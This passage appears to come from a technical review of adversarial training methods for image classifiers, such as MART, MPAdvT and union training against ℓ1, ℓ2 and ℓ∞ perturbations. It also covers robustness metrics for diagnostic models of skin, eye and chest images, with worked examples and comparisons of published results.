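The two groups disagree on MART, which beats standard adversarial training by about three points in one set of tests and loses by more than one in the other. Most of the disagreement comes from the baseline, whose scores differ by over three points between the groups, while MART's differ by 1.5 points or less. The choice of checkpoint is a likely reason. Networks often become less robust late in adversarial training, and Kanai and colleagues kept the version that did best against PGD. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe no such selection. In the original MART paper, standard adversarial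 training fell from 52.68% at its best to 49.31% at the end, while MART fell only from 58.56% to 57.39%, so stopping early helps the baseline more than MART. If this explanation is right, part of MART's advantage is protection against overfitting, which a developer can also get by saving the most robust checkpoint.

Results on other datasets are also mixed. Kanai and colleagues found that MART was ahead by 1.3 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

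MART compares less favourably when extra training data is used. Wang, Zou and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images and reported 65.04% accuracy for MART under PGD, ahead of 63.10% for RST, which applies the TRADES loss to the same images. Under AutoAttack, MART falls behind RST, scoring 56.29% against 59.53% on the public leaderboard that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues quote. Wang, Zou and colleagues have published the weights of this MART network and two others, so anyone can repeat such attacks. They do not address the lower scores on their code page.

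Tests with PGD make these methods look more robust than they are. Kanai and colleagues measured the logit margin, the difference between the logit of the true class and the largest other logit, on attacked training images. Standard adversarial training produces two clusters, hard images with margins near zero and easy ones with large margins. The weighted methods produce a single cluster near zero because they lower the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones. This leaves easy images like image A, which has a weight of 0.0009, vulnerable to a better attack.

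Treating hard images differently can still improve robustness. Kanai and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy for the easy images and switched to a one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, for the 40% of each batch with the smallest margins. They proved that, in a simplified model, this loss eventually makes margins twice as large as weighted cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio was 1.87. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Applying the new loss to all images worked less well because the network overfitted. The 1.4-point gain is well short of the eight points that MART had seemed to offer against PGD.

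In one experiment, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added a weighted mixture of PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples to RST and reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. This avoided the collapse but kept almost none of the benefit, since RST without weighting reached 59.53%.

MAAdvT keeps the cross-entropy loss on easy images at full weight, so it should avoid the worst of this problem. Xu and colleagues report that it withstands attacks on skin and eye images better than standard adversarial training does, but that comparison used four-step PGD, a weaker version of the attack that GAIRAT had easily withstood.

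## Training on several kinds and sizes of perturbation

Misclassification-aware training changes how much each image counts, but it uses the same type of attack and the same budget throughout. Two other methods vary the attack. Multi-perturbations adversarial training (MPAdvT), which Xu and colleagues designed for diagnostic models, varies the size of an ℓ∞ perturbation and the number of attack steps. Union training uses several types of perturbation, such as ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes or small rotations.

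Varying the size is the milder change, because a model that withstands every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 also withstands every perturbation within a budget of 0.01. Robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another, because a perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, show that neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ set of permitted perturbations contains the other exactly when the ℓ1 budget lies between ε∞ and d · ε∞, where ε∞ is the ℓ∞ budget and d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 values and ε∞ = 8/255, that range runs from 0.03 to 96 and includes the commonly used ℓ1 budget of 12.

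### The MPAdvT algorithm

A fixed budget is a real difficulty for diagnostic models. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that the AUC of an adversarially trained chest X-ray model dropped rapidly as the attack grew, and warns that training at one perturbation size may not protect against others. Dong and colleagues found that a smaller training budget improved a chest X-ray model's performance on clean images but could make it less robust. MPAdvT avoids choosing a single budget by drawing a new one for each batch:

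1. Take a random batch of training images.
2. Draw a number p between 0 and 1, a budget ε between 0.01 and 0.04, and a number of attack steps from 1 to 5.
3. If p is below 0.5, leave the whole batch unaltered.
4. Otherwise, shift each value in each image by a random amount between −ε and +ε, then run PGD for the drawn number of steps.
5. Update the weights using the ordinary loss on the resulting images, and take the next batch.

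The number p works as a coin toss, so on average half the batches stay clean. Over many batches, the algorithm minimises roughly

½ · E[ L(θ; x, y) ] + ½ · E[ L(θ; x′, y) ]

where the second average also runs over the random budgets and step counts. MPAdvT is thus half ordinary training, unlike standard adversarial training.

The attacked half is harsher than the test that Xu and colleagues used, which was four-step PGD at 4/255, or 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 81% of the drawn budgets are larger than that, from (0.04 − 0.0157)/0.03. The average budget is 0.025, about 6.4/255, and the largest is 0.04, or 10.2/255. These comparisons assume that the training and test budgets use the same scale. If the training budgets instead apply to normalised chest X-rays, a budget of 0.04 would change the original image by only about 2.3 grey levels.

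Besides varying the perturbation budget, MPAdvT adds clean batches to standard adversarial training. It may also use larger budgets on average, but Xu and colleagues do not list the fixed budget of their standard training in their experimental settings. To isolate the effect of variety, they would have needed to compare MPAdvT with a version that kept half the batches clean and set every attack's budget to 0.025. They report no such comparison, so any advantage of MPAdvT could come from the clean batches or the size of the budgets.

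MPAdvT requires half as many gradient calculations as training with a fixed four-step attack. An attacked batch needs an average of three for the attack and one for the update, while a clean batch needs only the one for the update. The overall average is 2.5 per batch.

PGD should keep every pixel value within ε of the original image, but the printed algorithm overwrites x with the perturbed image at each step and then clips around the new x. This limits the length of each step but not the total change. With an ε of 0.04, a step size of 0.01 and five steps, a value could move by 0.04 at the random start and by another 0.05 during the attack, a total of 23 grey levels instead of 10. This is probably a notation error, because the same paper defines PGD with clipping around the source image. If Xu and colleagues did run the printed version, their training perturbations exceeded the drawn budgets.

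### Average, maximum and multi steepest descent

Union training began with a different question: can one model resist several types of perturbation at once? Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives for it. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the sets of perturbations that the n attack types permit. The "avg" strategy trains on one adversarial example of each type:

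min over θ of E[ (1/n) · Σₖ max over δ in Sₖ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss:

min over θ of E[ maxₖ max over δ in Sₖ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Suppose a model gives a mole's true class a probability of 0.7 under an ℓ∞ attack, 0.5 under an ℓ2 attack and 0.2 under an ℓ1 attack. The losses are 0.36, 0.69 and 1.61. The avg strategy minimises their mean, 0.89, and trains the model on all three examples. The max strategy minimises the largest loss, 1.61, and trains the model only on the ℓ1 example. This matches an attacker who picks the worst attack type for each image. Researchers measure robustness to such an attacker with union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every type of attack.

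Both strategies need a good attack for each norm, and plain PGD is a poor one for ℓ1 because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh's replacement, SLIDE, changes all values whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, it would change about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at each step.

The avg and max strategies run each attack separately from start to finish. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into a single attack called multi steepest descent (MSD):

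1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take one trial step from δ for each norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
4. Project each trial perturbation back into the budget of its own norm.
5. Compute the loss for each trial, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss as the new δ.
6. Return to stage 2 for a set number of steps, then train on x + δ.

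The trial steps can differ a great deal. For an image of three values with the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and a step size of 1, they are:

| Norm | Change to value 1 | Change to value 2 | Change to value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| ℓ2 | +0.88 | −0.44 | +0.15 |
| ℓ1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In practice each norm has its own step size, and the ℓ1 step changes several values at once, as in SLIDE. An MSD attack can follow the ℓ∞ direction for a few steps and then switch to ℓ1, which an attack limited to one norm can't do. Each step ends with a projection, so the final perturbation still fits at least one of the budgets.

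### Why robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no training method can succeed against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1, so on its own it predicts the label only weakly. If the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

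Take d = 100, η = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.95, which makes the ℓ∞ budget 0.4. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.4 | ℓ1 attack, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |

When y is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is positive 97.7% of the time. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 0.4 from each of the 100 features, which moves the mean to −20. The ℓ1 attacker can change the features by a total of only 2, which lowers the mean to 18. However, the ℓ1 attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, while the ℓ∞ attacker can lower it only to 0.6.

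A classifier that combines both kinds of feature is subject to the same limit. Suppose an ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of a +1 input, and an ℓ∞ attacker adds 0.4 to every weak feature of a −1 input. In both cases, the strong feature is now −1 with probability 0.95, and the weak features have a mean of +0.2. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution, so any classifier labels the same share of each as +1, and its accuracies on the two add to 100%. The same argument applies with the labels swapped. The average accuracy over the two attacks therefore cannot exceed 50%.

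The conflict depends on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ budget in this example were 0.1, the attacked sum would have a mean of 10, and the first classifier would keep 84.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 96.4% under the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but measuring its severity for photographs requires experiments.

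They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. Here, the second attacker can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to one of N positions. The guaranteed average error approaches 50% as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction already give 49 positions.

### The first measurements, 2019 and 2020

Early experiments found a clear trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and another against ℓ1 attacks of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The first scored 71.0% and the second 66.2% when each was tested only against its own attack. Without a trade-off, a single network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the max strategy reached 61.1%. MNIST is an easier dataset but caused more problems, because networks trained on all three norms learned to mask their gradients, which made the ℓ1 and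 ℓ2 attacks used in training look weaker than they were.

The table gives union accuracies from these two groups. Maini and colleagues used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Avg | Max | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10, two norms | 16.4% | 59.4% | 61.1% | – |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10, three norms | 15.6% | 40.6% | 34.9% | 47.0% |
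| Maini and colleagues, MNIST, three norms | 3.7% | 34.9% | 42.1% | 58.4% |

Training on ℓ∞ alone protects poorly against a wider threat model, and all three forms of union training (avg, max and MSD) help. MSD's lead over avg and max is less certain, because those two strategies are hard to tune. In Maini and colleagues' search over training settings on MNIST, only about 10% of the max runs exceeded 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

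Tramèr and Boneh found that their union-trained CIFAR-10 networks classified all the attacked training images correctly, so the difficulty behind the trade-off was carrying that robustness over to new images. They suggest that the networks may memorise more because they fail to find features that withstand both attacks. The error against the worst attack was also close to the average error over the attacks, so most images were either safe from every attack or vulnerable to all of them.

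### Cheaper and more accurate union training

With three norms, the avg and max strategies take nearly three times as long as standard adversarial training because they run three complete attacks on every image. MSD takes about twice as long because it computes one gradient per step but must pass three trial images through the network to compare their losses. When Croce and Hein measured training times by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, an epoch of standard ℓ∞ training took 151 seconds.

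The table adds the union accuracy after three epochs of this fine-tuning and after full training from random weights. The full-training figures come from *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which takes all but its own result from Croce and Hein. The budgets are 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

| Method | Attack on each batch | Seconds per epoch | Union accuracy, fine-tuned | Union accuracy, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
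| SAT | One norm, drawn at random | 161 | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| Avg | All three | 479 | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| Max | All three, worst kept | 466 | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| MSD | Merged | 306 | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | 160 | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | – | – | 44.6% |

In these tests, MSD's only advantage over the max strategy was that it needed less computation. The twelve-point gap that Maini and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 was probably due largely to a poorly tuned max run.

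E-AT, Croce and Hein's own method, saves time by leaving out ℓ2 attacks. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier that withstands every perturbation in two sets also withstands every weighted average of them. For CIFAR-10, the permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations together include all ℓ2 perturbations up to a size of about 0.22, while their weighted averages include all those up to about 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein only conjecture that the same reasoning applies to them, but the results fit the conjecture. After three epochs of E-AT, the ResNet-18's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks had risen from 59.8% to 68.1%, even though E-AT used no such attacks in training.

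The shortcut fails when the ℓ2 budget is large. Jiang and Singh found that, with the budget raised to 1.5, E-AT had a union accuracy of 25.5% after full training, compared with 35.6% for the max strategy. Before using E-AT, a developer should check that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training can be expected to cover the chosen ℓ2 budget.

The conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness is mild at the usual budgets. E-AT raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 7.7% to 48.7%, while its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell only from 48.1% to 44.3%.

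RAMP is designed to limit the loss that remains. It picks the two norms whose budgets allow the largest regions of perturbations, usually ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and attacks each image under both. Its training loss has a max term, which is the higher of the two examples' cross-entropies, and a KL term, which pulls the prediction under the ℓ1 attack towards the prediction under the ℓ∞ attack. The KL term covers only images that the model still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, which avoids rewarding the model for repeating a wrong answer. This is almost the reverse of MAAdvT, whose stability term gives the most weight to misclassified images. In each epoch, RAMP also trains a copy of the network on clean images and adds to the adversarial update the parts of the clean update that point in a similar direction.

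For large networks, RAMP's gains over E-AT are worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, it raised the best union accuracy from 51.6% to 53.3%. On ImageNet, it raised a vision transformer's from 23.4% to 29.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Jiang and Singh also report significant margins over the max strategy, but their fine-tuning results do not support this. RAMP scores 60.1% against 60.0% at one set of budgets and 36.9% against 36.6% at another. After full training, it leads by 2.7 points at the first set of budgets and 1.5 points at the second, but by only 0.6 points at the usual budgets, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

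More recent improvements are small. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. Combining this penalty with RAMP raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with the larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

The avg and max strategies need more computation for every attack type added, which makes them impractical for long lists of attacks. SAT keeps computation constant by drawing one type at random for each batch, but a run of similar draws can undo robustness that the network has already gained. Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed a compromise, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2026, first released in November 2025). CAS also uses one attack per step but chooses it according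 to how useful each attack has recently been.

The choice is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while still playing. Each attack type is one machine. Its reward R has two parts. The first is how fast the model's loss under that attack has fallen over its recent uses. The second is a share of the changes in the losses under the other attacks, so an attack that damages robustness elsewhere loses reward. CAS gives each attack the score

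exp(α · R) + √( 2 · ln(N) / Nᵥ )

where N is the total number of choices so far, Nᵥ is the number of times CAS has chosen this attack, and α is 10 in the main experiments. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score, multiplied by a weight that the developer sets. The second term favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 choices, an attack with a reward of zero has a score of 2.18 if CAS has used it 10 times and 1.37 if it has used it 100 times.

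Wang, Wei and colleagues tested CAS with 21 attacks, including the three norms and adversarial versions of fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Fine-tuning took about 2,400 seconds with CAS and about 47,200 with the avg strategy. SAT was as fast as CAS, so nearly all of the time saved comes from using one attack per step. The weighted average of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.8% for CAS, 51.5% for avg and 51.4% for SAT, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the bandit adds little on this dataset. It helped more on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where CAS scored 57.8% and SAT 55.9%. These figures are averages over attacks and are not comparable with the union accuracies above, which count an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

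In the same experiments, training on ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks made a network more robust to most of the weather and distortion attacks, but training on most of the weather and distortion attacks made it less robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A developer who can train on only a few attack types should probably start with those three.

### Noise combined with rotation

Testing against a union of attack types still covers only attackers who use one type at a time. An attacker could also rotate an image slightly and then add noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested a limited version of this, in which the attacker splits the budget between types, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. For a max-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the union of noise and rotation to 56.0% against the mixture. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1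 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for linear classifiers, a mixture of two norms is no stronger than the union of the two.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, thought it unreasonable to make the attacker divide the perturbation budget between spatial changes and noise, since people can hardly see faint noise added to a rotated image. Their attacker applies the full rotation and shift, then the full noise. In a version of Tramèr and Boneh's example, they proved that no linear classifier can beat guessing against this attacker, although one can exceed 99% accuracy on clean inputs.

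They also trained networks with TRADES on different sets of perturbations. They tested each image with 300 combinations of rotation and shift, and with a strong noise attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the stability weight β set to 6.

| Perturbations in training | Clean | Noise or rotation | Rotation followed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 84.9% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Worse of noise and rotation | 84.7% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
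| Rotation followed by noise | 82.8% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice among noise, rotation and both | 83.7% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

Union training leaves the network very vulnerable to the combined attack. Surprisingly, training only on the combined attack works less well than choosing among all three at random. Rowe and colleagues suggest that the random choice keeps training from focusing too much on one kind of perturbation. The search for combined examples during training may also be too weak. It picks the worst of ten random rotations and shifts before adding noise, and the image it picks may not be the worst once noise is added.

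These results matter for diagnostic models because the angle of a photograph does not change what is wrong with a mole or a retina. Xu and colleagues randomly rotated and flipped the eye images when preparing them for training. But a random rotation is much easier to withstand than the worst one an attacker can find, and MPAdvT, as they describe it, attacks the images only with ℓ∞ noise.

### Random corruptions and diagnostic images

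Developers can also train on common image faults, such as blur, sensor noise or a change in brightness, choosing the type and strength at random. This needs no gradient search, so it takes little more computation than standard training. It helps with variation that is common in clinical images, since scanners and cameras differ and patients move, but it gives no assurance that the model will resist a deliberate attack.

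Jiang and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 show that a network can be robust to ordinary corruptions but not to adversarial attacks. A network designed for ordinary corruptions classified 91.1% of corrupted images correctly, against 75.5% for RAMP. On six attacks that neither network was trained on, including adversarial fog, snow and JPEG compression, RAMP had a union accuracy of 26.1%. The other network had 0%, because the JPEG attack succeeded on every image. Union training also does not reliably help with ordinary corruptions. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone scored 78.2% and 77.2% on the corrupted images, slightly better than RAMP.

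Hardly anyone has tested union training on diagnostic models. All the union accuracies above come from handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Wang, Wei and colleagues mention that medical images may contain deformations, flow-like distortions and bubble artefacts, but their experiments use no medical images. MPAdvT has been tested on skin, eye and chest images, but it varies only the size of the perturbation and the effort of the attack.

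Using the usual budgets for medical images would be risky. For ImageNet photographs, researchers commonly set the ℓ1 budget at 255. In a colour image with values from 0 to 1, this lets an attacker turn 85 black pixels white, enough for a 9 × 9 patch, which rarely changes what an everyday photograph shows. But in a retinal photograph reduced to 299 × 299 pixels, the earliest signs of diabetic retinopathy are red dots far smaller than this patch. An attacker could erase one or paint one in, and the correct diagnosis for the altered image might then differ from the original label. Union training with this budget would teach the model to ignore details that doctors look for. Anyone who applies it to diagnostic models would first have to find a budget for each norm that leaves the visible signs of disease intact.

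## How the robustness of a diagnostic model is measured

The same attack can appear mild by one measure and severe by another. The example below shows how, using invented probabilities for ten moles, two of them melanomas. The model classifies a mole as malignant when its predicted probability of melanoma is above 0.5, and an attacker has run PGD on every image.

| Mole | True class | Melanoma probability, clean | Melanoma probability, attacked | Answer before and after |
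|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Melanoma | 0.90 | 0.45 | malignant, benign |
| 2 | Melanoma | 0.40 | 0.15 | benign, benign |
| 3 | Benign | 0.05 | 0.10 | benign, benign |
| 4 | Benign | 0.08 | 0.20 | benign, benign |
| 5 | Benign | 0.12 | 0.25 | benign, benign |
| 6 | Benign | 0.15 | 0.30 | benign, benign |
| 7 | Benign | 0.20 | 0.40 | benign, benign |
| 8 | Benign | 0.30 | 0.55 | benign, malignant |
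| 9 | Benign | 0.35 | 0.70 | benign, malignant |
| 10 | Benign | 0.60 | 0.80 | malignant, malignant |

### Robust accuracy, fooling ratio and attacked AUC

As before, h(x) is the model's answer on a clean image, x′ is the attacked image and y is the correct label. Over n images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[h(x′) = y]

fooling ratio = (1/n) Σ 1[h(x′) ≠ h(x)]

The model classifies the clean images of all moles correctly except 2 and 10, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Under attack, only moles 3 to 7 remain correct, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. The attack changes the model's answer for moles 1, 8 and 9, so the fooling ratio is 30%. Moles 2 and 10 lower the robust accuracy but don't raise the fooling ratio, because the model was already wrong about them before the attack.

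The attacked AUC ignores the 0.5 threshold and compares the scores s(x′) of every melanoma i with those of every benign mole j. With P melanomas and N benign moles,

attacked AUC = (1/(P·N)) Σᵢ Σⱼ { 1[s(x′ᵢ) > s(x′ⱼ)] + ½ · 1[s(x′ᵢ) = s(x′ⱼ)] }

On clean images, the melanoma scores higher than the benign mole in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.94. Under attack, mole 1 scores higher than five benign moles and mole 2 scores higher than one, so the AUC falls to 6/16, or 0.38.

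In a binary task, robust accuracy plus fooling ratio equals clean accuracy plus twice the share of images that the attack turned from wrong to right. That share is normally zero for PGD, so the clean accuracy here is 50% + 30% = 80%. This rule helps check published figures. For the skin model without any defence, Xu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0.0% and a fooling ratio of 85.5%, which imply a clean accuracy of 85.5%, but they give 87.5%. The lower figure is probably right, since 324 of the 379 images is 85.5% and no whole number of images gives 87.5%.

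Many papers report an attack success rate instead, and its definition varies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) counts every image the model gets wrong after the attack, which would be 50% of the moles. A stricter version counts only images the model had classified correctly before the attack, which gives three out of eight, or 37.5%.

### What a constant predictor scores

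Now compare this model with one that gives every mole the same low probability of melanoma and so always answers "benign".

| Measure | Model, clean | Model, attacked | Constant predictor, clean or attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Fooling ratio | – | 30% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (melanomas found) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity (benign moles cleared) | 87.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
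| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 31% | 50% |

The constant predictor always predicts the majority class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the images, with or without an attack. It matches the real model on clean accuracy and beats it by 30 points under attack.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each class, which in a binary task means the average of sensitivity and specificity. Unlike plain accuracy, it does not reward a model for always predicting the most common class. On Messidor, which has four grades of diabetic retinopathy, a model that always answers "no retinopathy" has an accuracy of 46% but a balanced accuracy of 25%. The average can still hide a serious weakness, because a model that detects 50% of melanomas and correctly classifies 90% of benign moles has the same balanced accuracy as one with these figures reversed. Reports of robust accuracy on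 unbalanced medical images should therefore also give the sensitivity for each class, on both clean and attacked images.

A model can also predict the same class for every image even though its scores vary. Suppose it gives every benign mole a melanoma probability below 0.2 and every melanoma a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every image as benign, yet its AUC is 1, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would classify every image correctly. A sensitivity of zero with an AUC well above 0.5 therefore suggests a badly placed threshold. If the AUC is also 0.5, the scores rank melanomas above benign moles no better than chance.

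### When accuracy and AUC disagree

When Xu and colleagues attacked the chest X-ray model with generated perturbations (GAP), its accuracy on held-out images fell from 86.5% to 39.5%, but its AUC fell only from 0.807 to 0.748. The attack therefore appears much more damaging when measured by accuracy than by AUC.

An attack can lower a model's accuracy without changing its AUC. In the mole example, if an attacker adds 3 to the logit of every clean image, the lowest probability rises from 0.05 to 0.51. The model then calls all ten moles malignant, and its accuracy drops to 20%. The AUC is still 0.94 because the order of the scores has not changed.

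Something similar probably happened to the X-rays. If accuracy counts each label separately, missed findings can account for at most about five of the 60.5 percentage points of error, because only about 5% of the labels are positive. The remaining errors, more than half of all predictions, must have been false alarms. GAP's generator receives only the image, and raising nearly every score is an easy way to cause errors when most labels are negative. PGD uses each image's correct labels, so it can lower the scores of diseases that are present and raise the others. At 4/255, PGD left accuracy higher than GAP did, at 45.5%, but AUC far lower, at 0.308.

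A high AUC under attack is reassuring only if the attacker alters every image in the same way. If the attacker adds 3 to the logits of the benign moles and leaves those of the melanomas unchanged, the AUC drops from 0.94 to 0.38. A clinic cannot correct this by moving the threshold unless it knows which images the attacker altered.

An AUC near zero means that nearly every diseased image scores below nearly every healthy one. The skin model's AUC was 0.000 under four-step PGD. This follows from its robust accuracy of 0%, because a binary model that gets every image wrong at a single threshold has scored every melanoma below that threshold and every benign mole above it. Reversing the model's answers would make them all correct, but only on attacked images, and only because the attacker used the correct labels to compute the perturbations. With several classes, the AUC can be above zero even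 when robust accuracy is 0%, because a model can score a wrong class highest on every image and still score the correct class higher on images of that class than on some others. The eye model, for example, had a robust accuracy of 0% and an AUC of 0.263.

### Flip probability, Robust-Benchmark and MedMNIST-C

Flip probability measures how steady a model's answers are under ordinary changes, such as a picture that tilts a little further in each frame. For r sequences of n frames,

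flip probability = 1/(r(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ₌₂ⁿ 1[h(xⱼ) ≠ h(xⱼ₋₁)]

where the first sum runs over the sequences and the second over the frames of each. Suppose each of the ten moles has a sequence of five frames, which makes 40 comparisons. Seven moles keep the same answer throughout. One changes in the second frame and stays changed, one changes and later changes back, and one changes in every frame. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 flips, a flip probability of 17.5%.

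The mole whose prediction changed once and stayed changed has one flip, although its prediction differs from the original in all four altered frames. The mole whose prediction changed every time has four flips, but its prediction differs from the original in only two frames. Flip probability therefore needs to be reported with accuracy on the same frames. A model that always predicts the same class has a flip probability of zero, so the 0.0% that Xu and colleagues report for two models after MPAdvT is hard to interpret without other measures.

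The robustness test set, Robust-Benchmark, consists of test images from the skin, eye and chest collections, altered by 14 types of change at five severities. The changes are three kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, brightness, snow, spatter, and five geometric changes (rotation, scaling, shearing, tilting and shifting). The undefended skin, eye and chest models had flip probabilities of 9.52%, 12.36% and 38.09%. The chest figure may not be comparable with the other two, because the formula for flip probability does not specify how to compare the chest model's lists of 14 labels. If a change in any one label counts as a flip, the chest model has many more chances to flip.

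Xu and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that larger networks are less steady. Among three ResNet-family networks, flip probability on skin images rises with depth. The 50-layer network's is 0.12 times that of the main skin model, and the 152-layer network's is 0.49 times. But VGG19, which has more weights than any of the three, had the lowest flip probability of all, at 0.03 times that of the main skin model. Its clean accuracy of 83.4% is only three points above that of a constant predictor, so it may simply have classified most moles as benign.

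*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies faults that fit each kind of medical image, rather than effects such as snow, which make little sense in a photograph of a retina. Skin images get black corners from the dermatoscope and characters from the camera's overlay, microscope slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, and ultrasound images get speckle noise. The benchmark covers 12 datasets and nine imaging methods, with five severities. MediMeta-C, another benchmark of this kind, applies seven faults at five levels. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses it to test models that take both images and text.

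MedMNIST-C measures balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. For each fault c, it adds up a model's errors over the severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network, so that a hard fault doesn't dominate the average:

BE(c) = Σₛ BE(model, s, c) / Σₛ BE(AlexNet, s, c)

A relative version of the balanced error first subtracts each network's error on clean images. A model that always predicts the same class gets a perfect score on this version, because its error is the same on clean and damaged images, so the plain balanced error must be reported as well. Averaged over the 12 datasets, a ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on damaged ones, and a vision transformer's fell from 78.9% to 72.0%.

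Di Salvo and colleagues also show how much higher a model can score when it has trained on the same faults used to test it. Training a ResNet-18 on all the benchmark's faults raised its average AUC on damaged images by 9.2 points. When they tested each category of fault on a network trained only on the other categories, the gain was 4.0 points, hardly more than the 3.9 from RandAugment, a general-purpose method that alters training images at random.

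### The strength of the attack

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. A model may classify an image correctly under one attack and misclassify it under another, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender must show that no attack succeeds, because an attacker needs to find only one that does.

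Tests by Dong and colleagues on undefended ResNet-18 networks for two-class tasks show how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack.

| Attack | Eye model, 1/255 | Skin model, 1/255 | Skin model, 4/255 | Skin model, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 47.1% | 41.5% | 35.7% | 34.5% |
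| PGD, 20 steps | 21.3% | 38.4% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 13.3% | 45.1% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
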